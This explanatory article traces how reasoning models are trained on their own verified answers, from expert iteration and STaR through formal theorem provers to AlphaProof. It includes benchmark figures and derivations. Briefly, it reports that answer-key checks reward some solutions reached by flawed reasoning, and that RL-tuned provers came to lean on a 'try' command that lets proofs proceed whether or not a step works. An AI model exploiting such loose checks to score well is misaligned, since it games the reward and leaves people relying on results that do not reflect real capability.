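# From STaR and Expert Iteration to o1: The Training Methods Behind Reasoning Models

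## Training a language model on its own checked answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2017, researchers had already been publishing methods in which a system learns from its own attempts after something has checked them, and all of these methods use much the same loop.

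### Language models, written steps and rewards

For any stretch of text, a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

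Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training language models, says this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. When Lambert gives one such model the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

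Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It usually uses the same calculation as pretraining, adjusting the parameters to raise the summed log-probability of the tokens in each example. The model learns to imitate the examples, so the value of fine-tuning depends on their quality. Because people who can write good solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ask in *Beyond Human Data* whether a model could supply its own examples.

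The examples are worked solutions. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested its effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample problems in the prompt showed only answers, but when they also showed steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a set of school word problems, adding steps more than doubled the largest models' accuracy. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because having the model print a row of dots instead of the steps worked about as well as no steps at all. Putting the steps after the answer also worked about as well as no steps.

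However, Wei and colleagues saw improvement only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that their models scored lower on competition problems when they wrote out a solution before answering. Writing out steps helps a model that can reason well in them, which is a reason to train models to do so.

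To get several different attempts at one problem, a program has to draw tokens at random. Each complete attempt is called a sample, or rollout. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model produces a raw score z for each token, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and about 148 times as likely at 0.2. Near zero, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. The best temperature depends on the purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that, for one mid-sized code-writing model, 0.2 worked best when the model had a single try, and 0.8 when it had a hundred tries and only one needed to succeed.

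In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule a learner uses to choose its next action. A language model's action is to produce the next token, so the policy is the model. The reward is a number that scores what the learner did. In this line of methods, it usually arrives once, at the end of an attempt, and is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which with these scores is the share of attempts that succeed.

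### Problems that a program can check

A verifier is anything that judges an attempt. For a question with one right answer, it can be an answer key. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. For mathematics in a formal language, it is a proof checker. Rewards like these are called verifiable because a fixed check computes them, rather than a learned judge.

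A verifier can also be a model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. They labelled each training solution only by whether it reached the right final answer, and noted that this labels some solutions with flawed reasoning as correct. How often this happens varies with the model and the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence.

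Four sets of problems recur throughout this history.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with its final answer in a marked box where a program can find it.
- AIME is an annual contest of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) for students who did well in earlier rounds, with 15 questions in three hours and a whole number from 0 to 999 as every answer.
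- miniF2F, by Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, restates 488 olympiad, school and undergraduate problems in formal languages such as Lean, so that software can check every step of a proof.

Math benchmarks have quickly become too easy for the best models. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. By September 2024, leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that their scores no longer distinguished them, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The same happened in formal proof. By autumn 2026, several systems had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

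### The loop

With problems, a model and a verifier in hand, the common procedure is short.

1. Take a set of problems whose answers the verifier can check.
2. Have the current model attempt each problem, often several times.
3. Check every attempt.
4. Update the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

Singh and colleagues used one of the simplest versions of this method. They sampled solutions from the model, discarded those with a reward of 0, fine-tuned on the rest and repeated. The prompt included a few worked solutions as examples, but the model wrote every solution used for fine-tuning. Besides those examples, the method needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

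A model can improve by imitating its own output if that output is first filtered for correctness. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes attempt y, and r(y) is the reward, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, then the attempts that pass the check follow a distribution proportional to r(y) × p(y). On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, each correct solution's share of the filtered data is ten times its share of the raw output. Fine-tuning moves the model toward the filtered distribution, in the hope that whatever made those solutions work carries over to problems outside the training set.

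The published methods fill in the loop differently, and most of the differences come down to four choices.

The methods differ in how they generate attempts. Singh and colleagues drew many samples at a fairly high temperature. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early form of the loop for language models, took a single greedy attempt per problem. Expert iteration, the oldest of these methods, adds a search that explores many continuations and so finds better moves than the model would pick on its own.

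An answer key, unit tests, a proof checker or a trained model can check the answers. A trained model can grade each step as well as the final result.

The simplest way to handle failed attempts is to discard them. Zelikman and colleagues instead showed the model the correct answer to a problem it had missed and had it write an explanation that led to that answer. Policy-gradient methods, which are what most people mean by reinforcement learning, can also learn from a failed attempt directly by lowering its probability. It is unclear how much this helps. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training on correct samples alone was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms.

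In each round, both Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues collected a large batch of solutions and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, which kept it from drifting too far toward one task. Standard reinforcement learning updates the same model continually and draws each new batch from the latest version. Singh and colleagues avoided this mainly because it requires so much computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

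### A problem the model solves one time in ten

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of its attempts, and each round of training samples 8 answers. The chance that all 8 are wrong is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 57%. If one round of training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%, and the next round is more likely to have a correct answer to train on.

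The 57% figure is the model's pass@8 on that problem. In general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues give three programming problems on which a single sample from their model passed the tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting these rates into the formula, along with 0.1 and zero, shows that extra attempts help more on some problems than on others.

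| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from n samples, where n is larger than k. If c of the n samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. With one correct sample out of 8, the estimate of pass@4 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/8 into the first formula would give 41%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

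A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. One model might solve every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but pass@8 is 57% for the first and still 10% for the second. Only the first can learn anything new from its own samples. Real models fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

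When the success rate is zero, as in the bottom row of the table, the loop stops because a method that filters has no correct samples to fine-tune on. Policy-gradient training stops too. Its basic update multiplies each sample's reward by the direction in parameter space that makes the sample more likely, then averages the results, so the update is zero when every reward is zero. Methods that compare each attempt's score with the mean of its group also get a zero update, since every score equals the mean.

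The formula for temperature gives every token some probability above zero, so a success rate of exactly zero is rare. This makes little difference in training, because at a success rate of one in a million, 8 samples will contain a correct one only about 0.0008% of the time. Even a feasible problem can look impossible. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that with 8 samples a training run can observe only success rates in eighths. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time will show up as 0/8 in 43% of cases. With 16 samples, all of them will still be wrong in 18.5% of cases, by the arithmetic in *I-SDPO* (2026). For methods that compare attempts within a group, a group that is all correct is as useless as one that is all wrong, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a mixed group is most likely when the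 model succeeds half the time. Developers therefore commonly sample in advance and keep the problems that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, as Lambert describes.

A model that never solves a problem may still learn to solve it by also training on easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model the connections of a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked it to write the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never succeeded, either with ordinary policy-gradient training or with three more elaborate methods meant for scarce rewards. Then they mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve, and it eventually learned the hard ones too. Easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did not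 help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on the large graphs. This is one small model on an artificial task, so the particular mixture may not carry over to mathematics. But the result suggests that what a model can learn from its own checked answers depends on the whole range of problems it trains on and on what it can already do at the start.

OpenAI said it trained o1 with a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not publish the recipe. Lambert thinks the key ideas were already in print and the new models scaled them up. Others think o1 departs from earlier methods, particularly because it can detect its own mistakes partway through a long chain of thought and try another approach. Was o1 the product of this same loop with a better base model and far more computing power, or did it need something the earlier methods lacked?

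## Expert iteration in formal theorem proving

The oldest form of the loop comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their method, expert iteration, pairs a fast apprentice with a slow expert. The apprentice is the network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The expert is a tree search guided by the network. It tries many continuations, spends most of its time on moves that the network considers probable or that have turned out well so far, and usually finds a better move than the network does alone.

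In each round of training, the expert searches from many positions, and the network learns to imitate the moves the search chose. The improved network then strengthens the search by steering it away from bad moves, so the next round has better moves to imitate. The search discovers good plans and the network generalises from them, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the network has to do both. Anthony, Tian and Barber found that their method trained a better Hex player than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Their final system beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, without learning from human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero used much the same design at about the same time and reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi.

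### What proofs share with games

A program can check a formal proof, just as it can determine the result of a game. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user states a theorem and then applies short commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. One tactic might split a claim about all whole numbers into a base case and an inductive step. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it, and when no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole proof. Unlike an answer key, which covers only the final answer, the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step. The statement alone is enough to practise on, so no one has to supply a proof in advance.

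In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe two difficulties in theorem proving that games do not have. The first is that the choice of actions is unlimited. A Hex player can only pick an empty cell, but a tactic is a piece of text and may contain an expression that appears nowhere in the theorem, such as the particular number that proves a claim beginning "there exists an x". The second is the lack of an opponent. When a program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay at about the right difficulty. A prover works from a list of statements, and if one is far too hard, the rules don't supply an easier one to try first.

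### GPT-f: a language model proposes the steps

Language models dealt with the unlimited choice of actions. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover called GPT-f for Metamath, a formal system in which every step applies an earlier theorem by substituting expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the prover can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5 but leaves B open, and a mechanical procedure has no good way to find it. Metamath's library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. In GPT-f, a language model writes the missing expression as text.

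Polu and Sutskever trained the model to produce the next proof step for a given goal, using about 3 million steps from some 38,000 proofs in the library. To prove a new theorem, GPT-f runs a best-first search. It keeps a list of open goals, takes the one with the highest score, samples 32 steps for it, discards the invalid ones and adds any resulting subgoals to the list. A search stops after 128 such expansions. At first, a goal's score was the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps leading to it. Log-probabilities are negative, so each extra step lowers the score, and the search tends to work through shallow goals before deep ones.

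A better score would estimate whether a goal is provable. Each search proves some goals and fails to prove many others, and Polu and Sutskever used these results to train the same model to predict whether a goal would be proved. If a step creates several subgoals, all of them must be proved, so the score is the product of their probabilities. For example, two subgoals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.45.

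They then ran two rounds of search and retraining, and measured the share of held-out theorems the prover could prove in four attempts. These are the results for the 774-million-parameter model.

| What the model learned from its searches | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proofs it found | 42.6% | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| The proofs it found, and which goals were provable | 42.6% | 44.6% | 47.2% |

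This model barely improved by imitating its own proofs. Most of the gain came from learning to score goals, which directs the search and is trained on both the goals the search proved and those it failed to prove. A smaller model with 160 million parameters improved from 34.8% to 38.3% by training on its own proofs, and reached 40.7% when it also learned to score goals. New proofs may have added little for the larger model because the training theorems already had human proofs.

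The loop also used a lot of compute for the improvement it produced, with each round taking about 20,000 GPU-hours of proof search. Doubling the attempts per theorem from four to eight raised the share of theorems proved by four percentage points, nearly as much as both rounds together. Pretraining on web pages, code and mathematical text had added eleven. Polu and Sutskever also found that if they trained the model for too long on one round's data, it became overconfident on the training theorems, explored less, and did much worse in later rounds. Still, with 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.2% of its test set, against 21.2% for the best earlier system. It also found 23 proofs shorter than those in the Metamath library, and the library's maintainers accepted them.

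### Eight rounds in Lean

Two years later, Polu and colleagues ran the loop for longer, this time in Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long as in Metamath. They again used a model with 774 million parameters.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written tactics from mathlib, Lean's main library. Call the result θ₀.
2. Have θ₀ search once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems. Fine-tune θ₀ on the results to get θ₁, which can also score goals.
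3. Have the latest model search for proofs of all the training statements, expanding up to 512 goals per search and sampling 8 tactics for each.
4. Keep the successful searches, merge them with those from earlier rounds and remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune θ₀ on the merged data and the human tactics for one pass, then return to step 3 with the new model.

Every round therefore starts from θ₀, and only the collected proofs carry over. Removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the process stable.

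The score for a goal changed too. Instead of predicting whether a goal was provable, the model now predicted how long its proof would be, by choosing one of eleven categories. Category 0 meant that the search had found no proof, 1 meant a proof of more than 20 tactics, and 2 to 10 covered shorter and shorter proofs. If p_b is the probability the model gives to category b, the score is

v = (1/10) × Σ b × p_b,

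which runs from 0 for a goal that looks hopeless to 1 for one that looks nearly finished. The search therefore favours goals that seem close to a proof. This was only slightly better than the yes-or-no prediction. With it, θ₁ proved 56.3% of held-out mathlib theorems in a single attempt, compared with 55.6%.

Eight rounds of the loop raised that 56.3% to 62.6%. The number of training theorems the model could prove also rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average length of those proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. But progress slowed steadily, roughly following the logarithm of the number of rounds. If that trend had continued, another 6.3 points would have taken about 70 more rounds.

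Polu and colleagues estimated that searching with θ₁ without retraining improved results more slowly than expert iteration, even when the search was given all the extra computation that expert iteration had used. Repeated attempts still helped a great deal. Given eight attempts, θ₁ proved 66.3% of the held-out theorems, more than the final model proved in one. With 64 attempts each, the final model proved 75.8% and θ₁ proved 72.0%, so retraining enabled the model to prove some theorems that θ₁ had missed in 64 attempts.

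### Climbing from easy inequalities to hard ones

Theorem proving still had no opponent, but Polu and colleagues thought that a set of statements could take the opponent's place if it was large enough and varied enough in difficulty. The model would prove the easy statements first, learn from those proofs, and then prove somewhat harder ones.

To test this, they wrote a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One setting, from 0 to 6, controlled how many layers deep the combinations went, which largely determined how hard the result was to prove. A second setting, from 0 to 7, controlled how complicated the expressions were. They generated 100 statements for each pair of settings, 5,600 in all, and gave the model no proofs of these, only proofs of 100 separate inequalities of depth 1. Then they ran the loop alongside a control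 that kept sampling from the starting model without retraining it.

The loop eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities of depth 6, while the control proved none. The control searched for a proof of each statement once per round, which gave it fewer than ten tries at each, so its true chance of success may have been tiny rather than zero. Retraining on easier proofs raised that chance enough for the loop to find some. Three years later, Prakash and Buvanesh found the same effect with policy-gradient training on star graphs.

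The team then turned to competition mathematics. Mathlib has mostly general theorems and few exercises, so they translated 327 problems into Lean by hand, 302 from two textbooks for contest preparation and 25 from the MATH dataset. They added these and the inequalities to the mathlib theorems and ran the loop again. On the test half of miniF2F, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 33.6% to 36.6%, a gain of about seven of the 244 problems. Running the loop on mathlib alone had reached 35.2%. Across both halves of miniF2F, the provers solved 26 problems from the AMC 12, an American high-school contest, 6 from AIME and 2 adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although one of those two was much weaker than the original.

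The whole run took about 2,000 days of computation on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Each round ran about 33,200 searches at about 0.1 GPU-hours each, so search alone accounted for more than half of the total. The computation needed for search also limited the size of the model. Larger models succeeded more often per attempt, but a smaller model with more attempts often did better for the same computing budget.

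By the end, the model had solved only 100 of the 327 hand-translated problems. Polu and colleagues took this as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. They also reported that the model could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, so it could not solve most olympiad problems. Its individual steps were often impressive, but long arguments failed because the search would have needed far more computation to find several such steps in a row.

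### A cheaper way to the same score

Within months, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) reported in *Thor* that they had matched this result without expert iteration. They started from language models' difficulty with proof steps that cite library facts. Many steps cite such facts, and a library such as Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains more than 200,000 theorems, far too many to fit in a prompt. When their language model proposed a step that cited library facts, the step advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for steps that cited none.

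Isabelle, another proof assistant, already had a tool for this called Sledgehammer. It passes the current goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts to conventional automated provers, and if one succeeds, it rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle. Jiang and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on the steps in their training data. Wherever it worked, they replaced the human step with a marker, so the language model learned when to write the marker and hand the goal to Sledgehammer.

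On the miniF2F test problems, this raised the model's single-attempt score from 24.2% to 29.9%, compared with 24.6% to 29.6% for expert iteration. Jiang and colleagues estimated that repeating Polu's loop in Isabelle would take 500 hours on Google's TPU chips and 100 hours of human work to translate problems, while their own method needed few resources beyond those for ordinary training. Their computing estimate may well be too low, since Polu and colleagues had used about 48,000 GPU-hours, though on different hardware.

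The comparison is somewhat uneven. The two systems used different proof assistants, and expert iteration did better on the other half of miniF2F, with 33.6% against 28.3%. The 24.6% baseline also comes from an older model than the one that entered the loop, which scored 25.9%, so the loop contributed 3.7 of the five points. Thor still shows that, at the scale of 2022, a good tool could improve results as much as eight rounds of self-training. The methods are compatible, as Jiang and colleagues say, but Sledgehammer gives a one-time gain, while the loop can keep improving as long as it has suitable problems and enough computing power.

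### Written thoughts and whole proofs

The provers described so far wrote only formal steps. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a model write a short passage of English before each tactic, much as a chain of thought precedes an answer. Lean proofs contain no such passages, so GPT-4 wrote about 52,000 of them. For each one, GPT-4 received the current goal and the tactic a human had used, and had to explain the choice without appearing to know it in advance.

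Fine-tuning on these thoughts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 29.5% to 32.8%, with 32 attempts per problem. Two rounds of expert iteration then raised it to 34.0% and 34.8%. The team also ran expert iteration on a model that wrote no thoughts, and it gained 1.2 points, the same as the first round with thoughts. The loop and the written reasoning therefore seem to have helped independently, although 1.2 points is only three problems. In one successful proof, the thought contained an arithmetic mistake, but this did no harm because a Lean tactic did the calculation. Lean checks only the tactics, so the loop rewards thoughts only for the tactics that follow them.

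The team also abandoned best-first search because of the thoughts. Best-first search ranks goals by the probability of the text leading to them, and when most of that text is English, the ranking is no longer a good guide to the proof. They instead ran 32 independent attempts, skipping any tactic that Lean rejected.

*Goedel-Prover*, by Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), has the model write each whole proof without seeing Lean's response to any step. The expert here is repeated sampling plus a proof checker. The team focused on the supply of problems and trained two models to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Together with existing collections, these translations gave 1.78 million statements. Having two translators helped because small differences in wording can greatly affect whether the prover succeeds. In one case, it succeeded on 14 of 16 attempts when the translation spelled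 out what an even function is, and on none when the translation first gave that property a name.

In each of eight rounds, the prover attempted every statement 16 times. The team kept one correct proof for each statement solved and fine-tuned the same base model afresh. For the first round, they used proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, instead of the base model. The final prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for the DeepSeek model. Performance rose steadily as the team trained on proofs of more statements.

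Most of the computation again went into generating proof attempts. Sampling took 384 GPU-hours per round, while one pass of training took about 48. Checking the proofs took ten hours on 8,000 processors.

The Goedel-Prover team then tried GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods learn from failures as well as successes.

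| Final training stage | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | Uses of "try" per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 1.5 |
| Followed by DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 10.9 |
| Followed by GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 5.2 |

GRPO added three percentage points with 32 attempts, but only 0.4 points, or one problem, with 3,200. Lin, Tang and colleagues suspect that this further training made the proofs less varied, so extra attempts produced fewer new ones. The models had also started to habitually use "try", a command that lets a proof continue whether or not the next tactic works. Reinforcement learning brought DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 a similarly modest gain, from 48.2% to 50.0% with 32 attempts.

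### AlphaProof: the loop at full scale

Tree search returned with AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 in *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*. The company published the method over a year later, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025). A network with 3 billion parameters proposes Lean tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both. At a goal s, it chooses the tactic a with the highest value of

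Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a at goal s, and the sum counts its visits to all tactics at that goal. Q is higher when the remaining proof looks shorter. π is the network's probability for the tactic, τ is a temperature, and c is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore tries a tactic early if the network gives it a high probability, but the tactic's advantage shrinks with every visit unless the results are good. When a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search works first on the one that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any subgoal fails.

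Hubert and colleagues' training method is in substance expert iteration, though they describe it as reinforcement learning. The system discards failed attempts and trains the network to predict the tactics in successful ones, using the same loss function as ordinary fine-tuning. It updates one network continually, whereas Polu's loop returns to a fixed starting model. One tenth of each training batch still comes from human proofs.

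The biggest change was in the supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first try. But a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could learn from it by proving or disproving it. The system chose statements it had rarely tried or solved only some of the time, set aside those it had mastered, and searched longer on those it had recently failed to solve.

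For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used a language model to write hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, including simplifications, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then ran the whole training loop on those variants and the target. This provides a way to turn an impossible problem into a series of manageable ones, which Polu and colleagues had found missing from formal mathematics. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems this way, taking two to three days over each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range.

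The miniF2F test scores show how far the method had come, although the settings differ too much for a strict ranking.

| System | Statements in the training loop | How it finds a proof | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues (2022) | about 31,000 | best-first search | 36.6% |
| Goedel-Prover (2025) | 1.78 million | whole proofs, up to 25,600 attempts | 64.7% |
| AlphaProof (2025) | about 80 million | tree search, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | 96.3% |
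| AlphaProof with problem variants (2025) | about 80 million, plus variants | retraining, 500 TPU-days per problem | 99.6% |

How much of the rise came from scale is unknown. AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000, but the network, search, pretraining data and Lean had also improved, and no experiment separates their effects. AlphaProof's training curve is better evidence of what expert iteration contributed, because the architecture and search method stay fixed. The network started at the level it had reached by imitating human proofs and kept improving on problems it had never seen. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. As in Hex, the network learned from the results of search,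 then helped the search solve problems it could not have solved alone.

Other provers improved quickly without AlphaZero-style search during training. DeepSeek later tried tree search for its general reasoning model and gave it up. Hubert and colleagues report miniF2F scores of 80.7% for Kimina-Prover Preview and 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two provers from 2025 that mix explanations in ordinary language with formal proof. On the PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years since 1990, which AlphaProof's training left out, Kimina-Prover Preview solved 1.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 56.1% at its largest compute budget. By autumn 2026, several systems had solved the whole benchmark.

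## STaR: learning from explanations that reach the right answer

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to reasoning in ordinary language with STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They named expert iteration as their inspiration, but STaR has no search and no model that scores unfinished work. It only checks final answers against an answer key.

At the time, fine-tuning a model on explanations required people to write thousands of them. Putting only a handful in the prompt usually gave worse results than fine-tuning the model to answer directly. STaR starts with a handful of explanations, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationales, and has the model write thousands more.

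### One round of the algorithm

The inputs are a pretrained model M, a set of problems with answers but no explanations, and about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer.

1. Place the worked examples before each problem and have the current model write one rationale and an answer, using greedy decoding. In the first round, the current model is M.
2. Keep the rationale if its answer matches the key.
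3. Show the model the correct answer to each problem it missed, and have it write a rationale for that answer.
4. Keep these second attempts if they end in the right answer, but delete the hint from the prompt.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of M on everything kept.
6. Return to step 1 with the new model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

No one checks the reasoning in the rationales, so the method assumes that those leading to right answers are better, on the whole, than those leading to wrong ones. The first round of fine-tuning usually has 40 steps, and each later round has 20% more than the one before, because starting with fewer steps produced better final models.

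Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalization. The algorithm also runs without them, but it then makes no progress on problems the model cannot solve. Working backwards from a known answer is easier than finding the answer. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart. For the second attempt, the prompt marks the grocery cart "CORRECT". The model then writes that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, so it must be the cart. The training example pairs this explanation with the unmarked question, as if the model had worked it out unaided.

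### Why filtering is a policy gradient

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, discarding a model's failures and training it on its successes is nearly the same calculation as reinforcement learning.

Let x be a problem and y its correct answer. The model p writes a rationale r and an answer ŷ. The indicator 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected number of correct answers across the dataset is

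J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)].

Each expectation is a sum over every attempt the model could write, with each attempt's reward multiplied by its probability. Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities but leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient falls only on p. Since ∇p = p × ∇log p, the result is again an average over the model's own attempts:

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) × ∇log p(rᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

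Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are right. The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each attempt's log-probability by its reward, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and adds up the results. Filtering discards the five failures and fine-tunes on the three successes, which adds up the same three gradients. The step size can differ, since one method averages over eight attempts and the other over three, but the direction is the same. A reward of 0 only removes a failed attempt from the sum. Lowering its probability requires a negative weight, which later algorithms get by subtracting a baseline from the reward.

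The match is exact only when each step uses attempts sampled at random from the model it updates. Zelikman and colleagues name two approximations. STaR uses greedy decoding, which picks the model's most likely token at each position instead of sampling. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it toward rationales the model already finds likely. STaR also takes many gradient steps on one batch of attempts, all generated before the first step. Restarting from M in every round is a further departure, because from the second round on, the attempts come from a different model than the one being trained.

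Rationalization moves further from the formula, since its attempts come from a model that has seen the answer. Statisticians correct for sampling from the wrong distribution with an importance weight, which here would be

w = p(r, ŷ | x) / p(r, ŷ | x, hint).

If the model would write a certain explanation once in a hundred tries with the hint and once in a million without it, the exact weight is 1/10,000, but STaR uses 1. This lets the model learn from problems it would otherwise never solve, but it also trains the model at full strength on text that would barely affect the true gradient. Zelikman and colleagues described rationalization as an off-policy estimate of J, meaning one based on another policy's attempts, and left it to later work to determine when rationalization helps.

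### What it did for a 6-billion-parameter model

The experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five answer choices each, and people score 89% on it. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
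| GPT-J, examples with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% | not tested |

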